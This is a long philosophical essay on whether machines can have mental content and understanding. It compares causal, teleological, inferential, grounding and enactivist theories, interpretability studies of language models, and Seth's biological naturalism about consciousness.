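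Even if brains were quantum computers, digital computers could still do everything they do, given enough time and memory. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer with *n* quantum bits by keeping a list of 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers and updating it at each step. It can then calculate the probability of every result as accurately as we like. For 300 quantum bits, the list would have about 10<sup>90</sup> entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This makes the simulation hopelessly impractical, but the result is still computable. Campero and colleagues note that whether a quantum requirement would rule out digital computation depends partly on whether quantum computation itself counts as digital.

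Only non-computable effects would exclude digital computers in principle, and they are the part of Orch OR with the least support. None of the experiments on microtubules or anaesthetics tests whether the results of a collapse are non-computable. Nobody has proposed a specific non-computable rule for the results to follow, or shown how such a rule would help someone see that a theorem is true. The reason for expecting one is Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, which fails unless we can know that our own mathematical reasoning is free of error.

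If Penrose were right, we would have a Type B reason to deny that a programmed computer could match human understanding. But an engineer might still build a machine that understands, by making a device in which the same kind of collapse takes place.

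## What makes a mental state about something

A faster neuron, an electric field or a collapsing superposition might change what a person says, but none of them explains why her thoughts are about rain rather than snow. Philosophers have several theories that try to explain this. If computers lack content because they lack the brain's chemistry, we would expect at least one of these theories to involve chemistry.

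We can try the theories out on four systems, each with an internal state that seems to mean rain:

- Ann hears drops on the roof and comes to believe that it is raining.
- A sensor behind a car's windscreen shines infrared light into the glass. Drops on the outside let some of the light escape, so less of it comes back, a voltage changes and the wipers start.
- A robot lawnmower has a camera, a microphone and a digital computer. Its makers trained it by trial and error, penalising it for getting wet, and it now heads for the shed when rain starts.
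- A language model, which learned only from text, goes into a certain pattern of activity when it processes a passage in which it is raining.

### Causes, and the problem of error

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, cells in the visual part of the brain carry information about edges in much the same way.

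The American philosopher Fred Dretske strictly defined this kind of information. A state carries the information that it is raining only if the probability of rain, given the state and the background conditions, is 1. But the windscreen sensor also reacts to lawn sprinklers, so the probability of rain given its voltage is less than 1. At best, the voltage carries the information that it is raining *or* a sprinkler is on, which is true in both cases, so the sensor can never be wrong. Ann has the same problem if falling acorns can make her think it is raining. When they do, we would say she is mistaken, but on this theory she believes that it is raining or acorns are falling, which is true.

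According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that causes alone can't settle what a state is about. His solution was to consider how some causes depend on others. Acorns make Ann think of rain only because rain does. If rain had never had this effect on her, acorns wouldn't have it either, but she could learn to recognise acorns without losing her ability to recognise rain. So her belief is about rain. Rain and sprinklers, however, both affect the sensor only by putting water on the glass, so its voltage is at most about water on the glass.

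Neither version refers to what the state is made of. A machine would need a state that depends on rain in the right way, and a voltage can do that as well as a neuron can.

The language model has a less direct connection with rain. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text carries information about the world because the people who write it live there, and that we rely on similar chains of information when we learn about quarks or ancient cities. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant hurdle for such proposals, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "rain" often appears in novels, for example, so the model can infer little from it about the weather anywhere, though it could still learn what rain is generally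 like.

### States with a job to do

To explain how a state can be wrong, many philosophers add that it must have a function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to do so. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) credits this approach, known as teleosemantics, to Ruth Millikan, with elaborations by David Papineau and Karen Neander. On this view, a state means rain if selection preserved the mechanism that produces it because earlier states of the same kind corresponded to rain and so guided useful behaviour. A state that occurs when there is no rain is an error because it fails to perform its function.

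Dennett and Haugeland illustrate how much this makes content depend on history. They describe a vending machine that was built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as the quarter. The inside of the machine is the same however it got there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it would accept quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although the machine could acquire a new function as soon as someone puts it to use.

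Fodor objected that selection can't determine a mechanism's function precisely enough. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports a version of the objection in which all the small, dark flying things around an animal are flies. Selection would then have favoured the same mechanism whether its function was to detect flies or to detect small, dark flying things. Millikan answers by looking at what the rest of the animal needed from the mechanism, which was food. That helps with flies but is harder to apply to a belief that doesn't serve any one need.

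### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a freak event that creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, which he called Swampman. Suppose Ann has such a copy. When it starts to rain, the copy's brain goes into the same state as hers, and it reaches for an umbrella too. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so neither evolution nor learning has given its brain states any functions. On a teleological theory, none of its brain states are about rain.

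Many people find this hard to accept, though some defenders of teleosemantics accept it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes Nicholas Shea's less strict view, on which a system can acquire content once it learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. On that view, Ann's copy might have thoughts about rain after a few wet days.

The example is awkward for the brain-physics objection, because the copy has all of Ann's chemistry. If the copy still lacks content, as the most biological theory of content implies, then Searle was wrong that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, which is the first premise of his argument. If the copy does have thoughts about rain, then something about its present state must be enough. That could be its chemistry or its causal organisation, and we can't tell which from the example because the copy shares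 both with Ann.

### Breeding, training and design

If only evolution could give thoughts their content, most human thoughts would have none, since the ability to think about hamburgers, for example, didn't help our ancestors survive. A teleological theory therefore has to let learning confer functions too. A defender of the objection who drops the requirement about chemistry but insists on a natural history then needs a reason to exclude training.

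*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to reduce its errors, so the final strengths are there because of what they do. Unlike random mutation, training moves each connection in a direction that reduces error. This difference doesn't seem to matter for content, because a child who learns from corrections isn't changing at random either.

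A better objection is that people decide what counts as an error. An engineer gave the windscreen sensor its function, so the sensor's content seems to be borrowed from her, as an encyclopedia's is from its writers and readers. A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post made a similar point, that people tune both industrial controllers and language models and judge whether the tuning has worked.

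A state can have content of its own even if its function came from someone else's purposes. Breeders produced pointers by selecting dogs that froze and faced hidden birds. The breeders' aims explain why pointers do this, but when a pointer smells a partridge, its state is about the partridge whether or not anyone interprets it. A critic could say that dogs, unlike machines, already had minds before anyone bred them. That may be right, but then the problem with machines is that they had no minds to begin with, not that their selection was artificial.

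The mower also differs from the sensor in that nobody chose its rain-state. Training produced the state and kept it because it helped the mower stay drier. Some philosophers reply that staying dry doesn't matter *to the mower*, which doesn't have to keep itself alive.

### Meaning from inference

According to inferential-role theories, what a state is about depends on its role in inference. Ann's belief is about rain because it leads her to conclude that the washing will get wet and the roads will be slippery, and because she would give it up if she saw a dry street. A machine would need states that support enough of the same inferences. The sensor can make almost none of these inferences, while a good language model can produce more than Ann would ever think of.

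A network of inferences can be coherent without being about our world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that there are indefinitely many coherent networks, and that something has to pick out the right one. On Saturn's moon Titan, for example, liquid methane falls from the clouds, runs into lakes and evaporates. Many of our inferences about rain would also hold for methane on Titan, so those inferences alone don't determine that a thought is about water. We could add the inference that rain is safe to drink, but this rules out methane only if the state for "drink" is already about drinking.

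### The dictionary and the robot

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The entry for "rain" leads to more shapes, and the entries for those lead to others. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to neural networks that recognise things through the senses, and defining the other symbols in terms of the basic ones. A machine would then need to recognise rain when it encounters it, which favours the mower over the language model.

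Searle had already rejected this kind of solution when he argued that a robot's camera would only give the man more symbols he didn't understand. His argument assumes that a symbol can be about rain only if something inside the system knows where the symbol came from. Causal and teleological theories don't require this, and brains don't seem to meet this requirement. The cells in Ann's visual cortex respond to signals from other cells, and no cell knows that the signals started in her eyes.

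Harnad accepted that the Chinese room refutes the view that understanding is nothing but computation. But in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), he explained that the argument works only because the man can run the whole program himself and report that he doesn't understand. The man can't turn light into signals as a camera does, because that isn't computation. He would therefore be only part of a robot that needs its sensors, and his ignorance wouldn't show that the rest of the system lacks understanding. Harnad also thought Searle was wrong to conclude that we should study the brain instead, since many machines that combine computation with other processes would be nothing like a brain.

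In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) replied that nothing we know about brains suggests that adding sensors to a computer would give it the brain's causal powers. He also said that the new word "grounding" is unnecessary if it means content and irrelevant if it means anything else.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have a related worry, although they are much more optimistic about machines. Linking the word "rain" to a sensory representation of rain only connects one representation with another. It doesn't explain what makes the sensory one about rain. They imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have ever perceived and done. It would link the word to the sight and sound of rain, but it would have learned to do so from recordings of other people's contact with the world, much as a language model learns from their sentences.

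### Whether anything has meaning of its own

Searle thought that beliefs have a kind of content that no theory of causes or functions captures, and he tied this content to consciousness. In the 1993 article, he wrote that all mental processes are either conscious or potentially so. On this view, Ann's belief can still be about rain while she sleeps, because she could wake up and think it consciously.

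He argued for this in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. We always think of things under some aspect, so Ann can believe that water is falling without believing that H<sub>2</sub>O is falling, although the same stuff causes both beliefs. Searle argued that no facts about behaviour or neurons, described without reference to consciousness, could settle which of the two she believes. But the two beliefs lead to different inferences. If Ann believes that H<sub>2</sub>O is falling, she is ready to conclude that hydrogen is falling. Searle would say that the same problem arises for the inferences, so his argument depends on whether a whole network of inferences and causes could settle which belief she has without reference to consciousness.

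Harnad agreed with Searle about consciousness. In a reply printed with Searle's article, he wrote that there is only one kind of meaning, the kind his thoughts have when he has something in mind, and that there is something it is like to have that kind of meaning. He didn't claim to know whether the thoughts of a robot that could do everything we do would have it.

If they are right, a computer's states can be about something only if the computer is conscious, so the objection needs a mechanism for consciousness rather than a separate one for aboutness.

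Dennett denied that anything has this intrinsic kind of content. If you write a shopping list on paper, the ink marks have only derived intentionality. He claimed that if you memorise the list instead, whatever stores it in your brain has exactly the same status as the ink.

To illustrate the disagreement, Dennett imagined taking a man called Jones to a planet with "schmorses", animals that only experts can tell apart from horses. Jones sees one. Searle, Fodor and Dretske thought there must be a fact about whether he wrongly believes he sees a horse or rightly believes he sees a schmorse. Dennett thought the case is like the vending machine in Panama, and that we can describe Jones's belief in whichever way is most useful.

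The paper list gets its meaning from the shopper, which leaves the problem of where the brain's version gets its meaning. Dennett's answer was natural selection, which designed brains without having any thoughts. On his view, there is no special kind of content for the brain's chemistry to produce, and Ann's rain-state differs from the mower's in history and complexity but not in kind.

Ann's belief is about rain on all the other theories. The three machines do better on some of them than on others:

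| What gives a state its content | What a machine would need | Sensor | Mower | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | A state that depends on rain | Water on glass, at most | Yes | Only through what people write |
| Function | A history in which tracking rain preserved the state | Only its designer's purpose | Yes, if training counts | Perhaps, if training counts |
| Inferences | Enough of the right conclusions | No | A few | Very many |
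| Grounding | Symbols tied to an ability to recognise rain | No | Partly | No |
| Consciousness (Searle) | The brain's power to cause consciousness | No | Not by running a program | Not by running a program |

Chemistry could matter only in the last row, and only if consciousness depends on it.

### What language models' internal states track

The word "rain" in a language model's output refers to rain in at least a derived sense, because English speakers use it that way. It is harder to tell whether the model's internal states are about rain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses three tests for whether an internal state represents something: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing.

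Researchers have plenty of evidence for the first test. Williams describes a study in which words for similar colours produced similar patterns of activity in several language models, and another in which researchers could read the dates and places of events from a model's activity. But he warns that such correspondences are easy to find. The model's activity might match patterns in how people *talk* about colours, which in turn match the colours. He thinks a correspondence gives a state its content only if the system succeeds at some task because it uses that correspondence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that researchers may be able to decode information from a model that the model doesn't use.

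A model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello does better on the second test. It developed an internal record of which pieces were on which squares. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers altered this record, the model's predicted moves changed systematically. The record can also be wrong, so the model seems to pass all three tests. But the moves in an Othello game completely determine the board, whereas no text completely determines the weather.

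In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to connect words with the situations in which people say them. They used transcripts of children talking with adults, with notes about what is happening, such as "runs to toy box". They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for when it appears in a note and one for when someone says it. A model therefore had no advance sign that the "book" in a note was related to the spoken "book".

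They trained small models from scratch to predict the next word, repeating each experiment with five random starting points, and tested them on 100 common nouns. In one test, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the model expected the spoken "book" to come next. They compared this with the same test when the note mentioned one of the other 99 nouns instead, such as "toy". Their measure was the average of

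log [*P*(spoken word | matching note) / *P*(spoken word | other note)].

For example, if a model gave "book" a probability of 0.2 after the matching note and 0.05 after another, the ratio would be 4, and its base-2 logarithm would be 2 bits.

Matching notes consistently made the spoken word easier to predict, and simple statistics about which words occur together couldn't fully explain this. The effect came mainly from the network's middle layers, where certain components carried information from the "book" in the note to the point where the model predicted the next word. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, learned to do this, as did a newer design called a state-space model. An older design that compresses everything it has read into a running summary did not. Wu and colleagues saw similar trends when they replaced the notes with images.

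This is good evidence that models can learn such connections without anyone building them in. But in the main experiment the notes are words too, so the models learned that one set of symbols helps to predict another. Searle said a camera would give his robot nothing more than this. The images are closer to the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model given pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, unless training selected its states for carrying information about something beyond them.

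They think that language models can meet this condition through fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further to give helpful and accurate answers. Whether an answer about rain is accurate depends on rain, so fine-tuning should preserve states that carry information about it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the right thing to ask about but argues that the problem remains unsolved. One difficulty is that people often judge the answers, so if they have a false belief about rain, training will reward the model for answers that match it. The function of the model's states may therefore be to track what people believe about rain rather than rain itself. Wherever those beliefs are true, selection favors both functions equally, which is the same problem Fodor raised about the flies.

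The problem is less serious for robots that learn by acting. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. Whether an action succeeds doesn't depend on what anyone believes, just as a mower left out in the rain gets wet regardless of what people think the weather is.

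## Whether understanding needs a living body

A robot lawnmower heads for its shed when it rains because its makers penalised it for getting wet during training. They could just as easily have trained it to look for puddles. Rain may make the mower rust, but the mower doesn't act to prevent or repair the damage. Some philosophers conclude that rain means nothing to the mower. They think meaning arises because organisms have to keep themselves alive, so things can go well or badly for them.

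This view belongs to a tradition called enactivism, whose best-known defenders are the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. Like the theories based on selected functions, it ties meaning to what a state does for an organism. But on this view meaning depends on what the organism needs now, not on its history, which makes Swampman easier to explain. Ann's molecule-for-molecule copy has no ancestors and has learned nothing, but food matters to it from the first moment because it will die if it doesn't eat.

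### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

An organism's metabolism is the network of chemical reactions through which it takes in energy and materials and uses them to build, repair and run itself. In the 1970s, Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, for what they thought distinguishes living things. An autopoietic system continually remakes its own parts and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. For example, a cell's enzymes help to make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but doesn't make itself.

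Organisms are also precarious, meaning their processes would run down if they stopped supporting one another. Unlike a stone, which can last a million years without doing anything, an active cell falls apart if it stops working.

The standard example is a bacterium in water that contains more sugar on one side than on the other. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that *E. coli* compares the current level of useful chemicals with the level a few seconds earlier. If conditions are improving, it keeps swimming straight, but if they are getting worse, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It drifts towards the sugar without ever working out where the sugar is, because it swims for longer in good directions than in bad ones.

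Varela pointed out that sugar has the same chemistry whether or not any bacteria exist, but that it is *food* only for something whose metabolism can use it. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way a bacterium, by keeping itself going, gives its surroundings a significance they would otherwise lack.

Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis alone doesn't explain why more sugar is *better* for a cell that already has enough to survive, because a cell either goes on producing itself or dies. He added the requirement of adaptivity: an organism must detect when it is heading towards conditions that would kill it and act in time to avoid them. A candle flame shows why this requirement is needed. The flame is precarious, because it lasts only while its heat keeps melting wax and drawing in air. A draught is in a way bad for it, but the flame does nothing to counter the draught.

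This is a reasonable account of how things can be good or bad for an organism, but it doesn't establish that any of the organism's states are *about* those things. Vitamin D, for example, is good for people who have never heard of it. In *E. coli*, more of a protein called CheY becomes active as sugar levels fall, which makes the bacterium more likely to tumble. We could take CheY's activity to mean that there is less sugar, that there is less food, or just that things are getting worse. These three normally go together, so we can't use the bacterium's needs to choose between them. Accounts based on selected functions have the same problem in the case of the flies.

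Sensing can also be only loosely connected to metabolism. In 1969, Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* that couldn't use the sugar galactose still swam towards it, which shows that this bacterium detects the sugar without first benefiting from it. An enactivist can still call this the bacterium's mistake, and being able to do so is an advantage of the theory. Seth cites other research suggesting that bacterial steering may be inseparable from metabolism, and some species do seem to respond to changes in their own energy supply.

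The story about the burned hamburger also differs greatly from the case of sugar, because the reader has nothing to gain or lose from whether the man ate the hamburger. Enactivists reply that social life and language have given people many concerns besides staying alive. That seems right, but then social life and language explain most of what the story means to the reader, and what metabolism adds is less clear. A hunger striker acts against her body's needs, yet she understands the word "food" as well as anybody. *Authors’ Response*, a contribution to a debate on enactivism, describes sense-making as a problematic concept that may make cognition harder to explain.

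### Seth's doubts about computation

Seth's 2025 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* is about consciousness. He argues that an ordinary computer could be conscious only if some computation is enough for consciousness and silicon can carry out that computation. He doesn't claim to refute either idea, but he thinks people accept them too easily.

His main reason is that we can't separate what brains do from what they are. He uses Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, and adds a 2023 study suggesting that neurons fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. If so, the same spike could both signal to other neurons and protect the neuron that fires it. A chip has no such by-products, so it would not need these spikes to protect itself. As with neuropeptides, this is a bigger problem for replacing neurons one by one than for simulating a whole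 brain.

Another of Seth's arguments starts from Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation. Ordinary software is "immortal" because we can copy it to a new machine when the old one breaks. This works only if the hardware keeps every 0 and 1 exact, and correcting errors takes energy. Brains use very little energy, so they probably don't compute this way. If they compute at all, their computations may depend on the peculiarities of each brain and end when that brain dies. Seth likes this argument because even someone who thinks the mind is computational could accept it.

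He illustrates the idea with an experiment on silicon. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson configured chips by a kind of artificial evolution, keeping the configurations that performed best and varying them. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on room temperature, so he tried running the process in fridges set to different temperatures. Nobody could have expected these circuits to work on another kind of hardware. But Thompson's chips were not alive, so the example also shows that a system's function can be inseparable from its material without life being involved.

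Like Milinkovic and Aru, Seth doubts that brains have separate levels in the way that computers have software and hardware. He mentions recent methods for measuring whether small details improve predictions about a system's large-scale behaviour, which may help researchers find out how far brains differ from computers in this respect. Even if they differ a great deal, the small details might contribute to consciousness only by affecting the larger pattern.

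### From regulating a body to being alive

The positive part of Seth's argument goes roughly like this:

1. What we consciously perceive is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain predicts the signals, compares them with the ones that arrive, and corrects its guess when they differ. This is the theory called predictive processing.
2. The brain makes similar guesses about signals from inside the body, and these guesses are the basis of emotions and moods.
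3. Guesses about the body are mainly for controlling it. A prediction can act as a target that the body then meets. Blood pressure rises briefly when we stand up, for example, which prevents us from fainting.
4. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad, whereas vision presents us with objects in space.
5. The need to stay alive applies at every level of the body. Each neuron has to maintain itself too, so there is no point at which the living process stops and mere hardware begins.
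6. So consciousness probably depends on being alive.

An engineer could build much of what the first three steps describe. For example, a robot could predict the temperature of its motor and slow down to keep the prediction true. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, which Seth supports with the free energy principle, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

An organism's model of its normal condition assigns a probability *p*(*o*) to each sensory reading *o*, such as a body temperature of 41°C. The reading's surprisal is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*o*), so a reading with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Organisms that stay alive mostly stay in the conditions they expect, so their average surprisal is low.

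To calculate surprisal exactly, an organism would have to consider every possible cause of the reading. According to the theory, it reduces a more manageable quantity:

free energy = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*o*) + gap

Free energy is never lower than surprisal, and the gap between them measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes is from the best guess it could make. The organism can reduce free energy by improving its guess, which is perception, or by acting to get a less surprising reading, for instance by moving into the shade. Under common simplifying assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction errors.

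Physicists also use "free energy" for the energy in a system that is available to do work, which living things get from food or sunlight. Seth suggests that cells using this energy to maintain themselves and brains reducing their prediction errors may, in some physical sense, be doing the same thing. He acknowledges that people still dispute what the equivalence means. He relies partly on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. But this principle connects prediction with energy in any physical system that makes predictions, including a laptop, so it doesn't give metabolism a special role.

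Seth comes closer to naming a specific process when he describes the biochemist Nick Lane's work. A bacterium's metabolism maintains a voltage across its membrane, and Lane proposes that this voltage gives the cell a kind of overall reading of how well it is doing. He thinks this is the physical basis of feeling. Mitochondria, which release energy in our cells, descend from bacteria and have similar membranes. Lane thinks that their electric fields influence neurons, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields. Unlike most proposals about life in general, this one could lead to experiments. But a drug that interferes with mitochondria also interferes with a neuron's energy supply, so unconsciousness alone wouldn't show that the fields were responsible.

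Seth concludes that a conscious AI would probably have to be alive, though he says that his case is not watertight and may be completely wrong. He doesn't think that all living things are conscious, or that life has to be based on carbon.

Even if this is right, conclusions about understanding need further argument. Seth treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and accepts that an accurate enough simulation of it may count as the real thing. He allows that computers might never achieve some biological forms of intelligence, but his case doesn't depend on this. So he gives little reason to doubt that computers can be competent. If he is right about consciousness, computers lack a conscious grasp of meaning. To conclude that their states aren't about anything, we would have to add either Searle's claim that content depends on consciousness or the enactivists' claim that it depends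 on having needs. Seth mentions in a footnote that genuine understanding might require a body and an environment whether or not consciousness does, but he doesn't argue for this.

### A spider in its den

Godfrey-Smith agrees with Seth that biology matters but disagrees with him about prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), his commentary on Seth's article, he considers the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all its life in a den, ambushing passing prey. Staying there another day would keep its experience predictable, but no female will come to it, so it will never mate if it never leaves. Males that take risks will leave more offspring than males that avoid surprises.

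Seth had said, in reply to a similar objection, that living things have to let some conditions change in order to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same. A spider that leaves its den to reproduce could have kept its body stable by staying there.

Godfrey-Smith adds the example of corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea. A coral that does this at the same time as its neighbours has acted well, because fertilisation is more likely. But the coral never gets a signal about whether it succeeded, so acting well can't be a matter of making its future sensations more predictable. He concludes that prediction is for the sake of action, and that Seth has this the wrong way round.

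The spider is also a problem for enactivists. If things are good or bad for an organism only because they help or hinder its survival, leaving the den looks like a mistake. Enactivists could say that mating matters to the spider too, but then they need a source of value other than self-maintenance. The obvious candidate is natural selection, but if they appeal to it, their theory loses its advantage in the case of Swampman.

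### Whether only living things have these properties

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, another commentary on Seth, Kleiner welcomes the challenge to computational functionalism but doubts that only living things have the properties Seth discusses. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle in AI systems, and they build chips that work in continuous time and robots with bodies. If self-maintenance gave organisms an advantage, it might be useful in machines too.

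Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they propose a specific property, engineers may soon build it into something we wouldn't normally call alive, and the theory will imply that this thing is conscious or living. If they respond by choosing whichever properties machines don't yet have, they will have to keep changing their theory as machines improve.

Kleiner suggests a definition that would avoid both. Putnam, a functionalist, described the organisation needed to feel pain as a kind of abstract machine. Kleiner generalises this to any mathematical description, and defines biological naturalism as the view that no such description captures what all creatures that feel pain have in common. If this view is right, engineers couldn't make something conscious by building it to the right design, because they need a formal description of whatever they build.

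This rules out conscious machines of that kind, but it also seems to rule out giving a mechanism. If biologists discovered the process responsible for pain and described it precisely, they would have produced a description that can't exist under Kleiner's definition. The definition makes biological naturalism clearer but much harder to support.

Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, comes from a field associated with the biologist Michael Levin, who studies surprising abilities in simple living systems. His group has made "anthrobots" from human windpipe cells, which normally stay in place but can move around when they assemble themselves in a dish. Seth sees such results as a sign of how much living material can do. *Diverse Intelligence* instead concludes that unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, make it very unlikely that we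 can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

The hybrids make it hard to draw a sharp line between living and artificial things. But anthrobots are made of living cells, so they are not evidence that a silicon chip could be conscious. They count against the claim that a chip certainly couldn't be, but Seth doesn't claim to be certain.

Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that a wide range of views link consciousness closely to biology without reaching any conclusion about machines. For example, consciousness might have evolved to help animals regulate their bodies, just as wings evolved for flight, but engineers could still reproduce it for some other purpose.

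### Godfrey-Smith's alternative

Godfrey-Smith thinks philosophers have pictured the brain's material too much like ordinary machinery. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. He thought we would see only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. We have no reliable intuitions about what such a process can produce. This is a good reply to people who find it obvious that matter can't think, though we may not have reliable intuitions about billions of transistors either.

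Godfrey-Smith describes what bacteria do as "proto-cognitive". Bacteria sense and respond to their surroundings in ways that keep them alive, which gives them a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera has. A camera senses and computes, but it doesn't maintain a metabolism or control its own boundary. Godfrey-Smith thinks experiences probably require the more complex sensing and acting that animals do, and he doesn't conclude that bacteria have them.

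Unlike Searle, he accepts that computers really sense, remember and infer, in a broad sense. He thinks they do so differently from living things, because a brain's information processing is bound up with its metabolism. His view is therefore Type B in Klatzmann and Doerig's terms. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), he denies that two systems could have exactly the same internal activity and outward behavior and differ only in whether they are conscious.

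This leads Godfrey-Smith to reject Chalmers's thought experiment about switching between neurons and chips. He argues that a silicon controller could never match a brain exactly, so at a fine enough level the person's thinking and behaviour would change. But he also points out that a neuron doesn't respond identically to the same stimulus each time. If a person's experience survives these ordinary variations, it might survive equally small differences between a neuron and a chip. He would reply that the variations help a brain to learn, so a chip's designers would have to reproduce them.

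Alex Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith does not explain how life arises from physical processes, how simple cognition arises from life, or how experience arises from cognition in a living body. He attributes this largely to the nature of metabolism and its division into modules. This bears on machine understanding because the more self-contained these modules are, the easier it should be to separate a brain's information processing from the chemistry that supports it.

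More recently, Godfrey-Smith has proposed a narrower candidate, the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. These rhythms change when people fall asleep, go under anaesthesia or pay attention. Similar rhythms occur in flies, bees and octopuses. Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues could tell from the rhythms in a fly's brain which object it was attending to. When they activated a reward circuit to make the fly attend to an object it would normally find less interesting, the rhythms changed to match.

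Godfrey-Smith admits this shows only an association, and that many neuroscientists think the rhythms are by-products, like the hum of an old computer. He finds it more telling that people did better on memory tasks when researchers used a scalp device to make one slow rhythm more synchronised. That suggests the rhythms affect memory, but people can remember better without being more conscious.

A computer can calculate how these rhythms behave, but charged particles don't flow back and forth across its components as they do across cell membranes. Godfrey-Smith thinks that an artificial system with real rhythms would need a new kind of hardware and "might not be fully alive". So his best-supported candidate doesn't require metabolism itself. He also thinks that biology probably matters much more to feeling than to intelligence. His view therefore gives little reason to deny that a computer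 could be competent, and perhaps not much reason to deny that its states could have content.

### Machines with something to lose

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a self-regulating machine called the homeostat in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a needle that was supposed to stay near the middle of its range. When a needle strayed too far, the unit changed its own settings at random until the needles settled, but nothing bad happened to the machine if they never did.

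In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft bodies full of sensors, so that the robots could detect damage and would have to protect themselves from it. Man and Damasio hoped that such robots would have something equivalent to feelings and would care about what they did.

| System | Responds when conditions get worse | Depends on its own activity to last | Makes its own parts and boundary |
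|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | Yes | No |
| Ashby's homeostat | Yes | No | No |
| Man and Damasio's proposed robot | Yes | Yes | At most, small repairs |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried part of the idea in software in 2022. Their neural network classified pictures of digits or clothes, and the results changed how quickly its artificial neurons learned, so a picture could do the network good or harm. This helped it adapt when the researchers changed which labels went with which pictures. The experiment suggests that something like needs can improve competence, although the harm was only a change in some numbers and never put the computer in danger.

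Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated autopoiesis in 1974. On a grid, simulated particles joined to form a closed membrane, and when it broke, new particles repaired it. If this pattern is really alive, then a program can be alive. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts Seth's position with that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that life is computational. On their view, requiring life wouldn't obviously exclude computers. But an enactivist can reply that the simulated membrane held things together only on the grid, just as simulated rain doesn't make anything wet. A living thing's needs would then have to be physical, and a program couldn't have them just by running.

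A robot that had to find power and avoid damage would have physical needs. It could refute the enactivists or satisfy them, depending on what they think is important about life. If the important thing is having something to lose, the robot would qualify. It would be a programmed machine with states that mattered to it, although the program alone wouldn't make them matter. Enactivists could welcome this result, but they could no longer use their theory to rule out programmed machines.

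If autopoiesis is essential, the robot wouldn't qualify. Seth says that robots could have real, though non-biological, ways of keeping their condition stable, but that this would not be autopoiesis. Anyone who thinks autopoiesis is essential has to explain what making one's own parts adds to having needs. A patient who depends on a ventilator, a feeding tube and a dialysis machine relies on other people for much of the work of keeping her alive, but she still understands them. Her cells still make their own proteins. But suppose doctors could deliver finished proteins to her neurons, which then stopped making them but otherwise worked as before. It is hard to see why her thoughts would stop being about anything.

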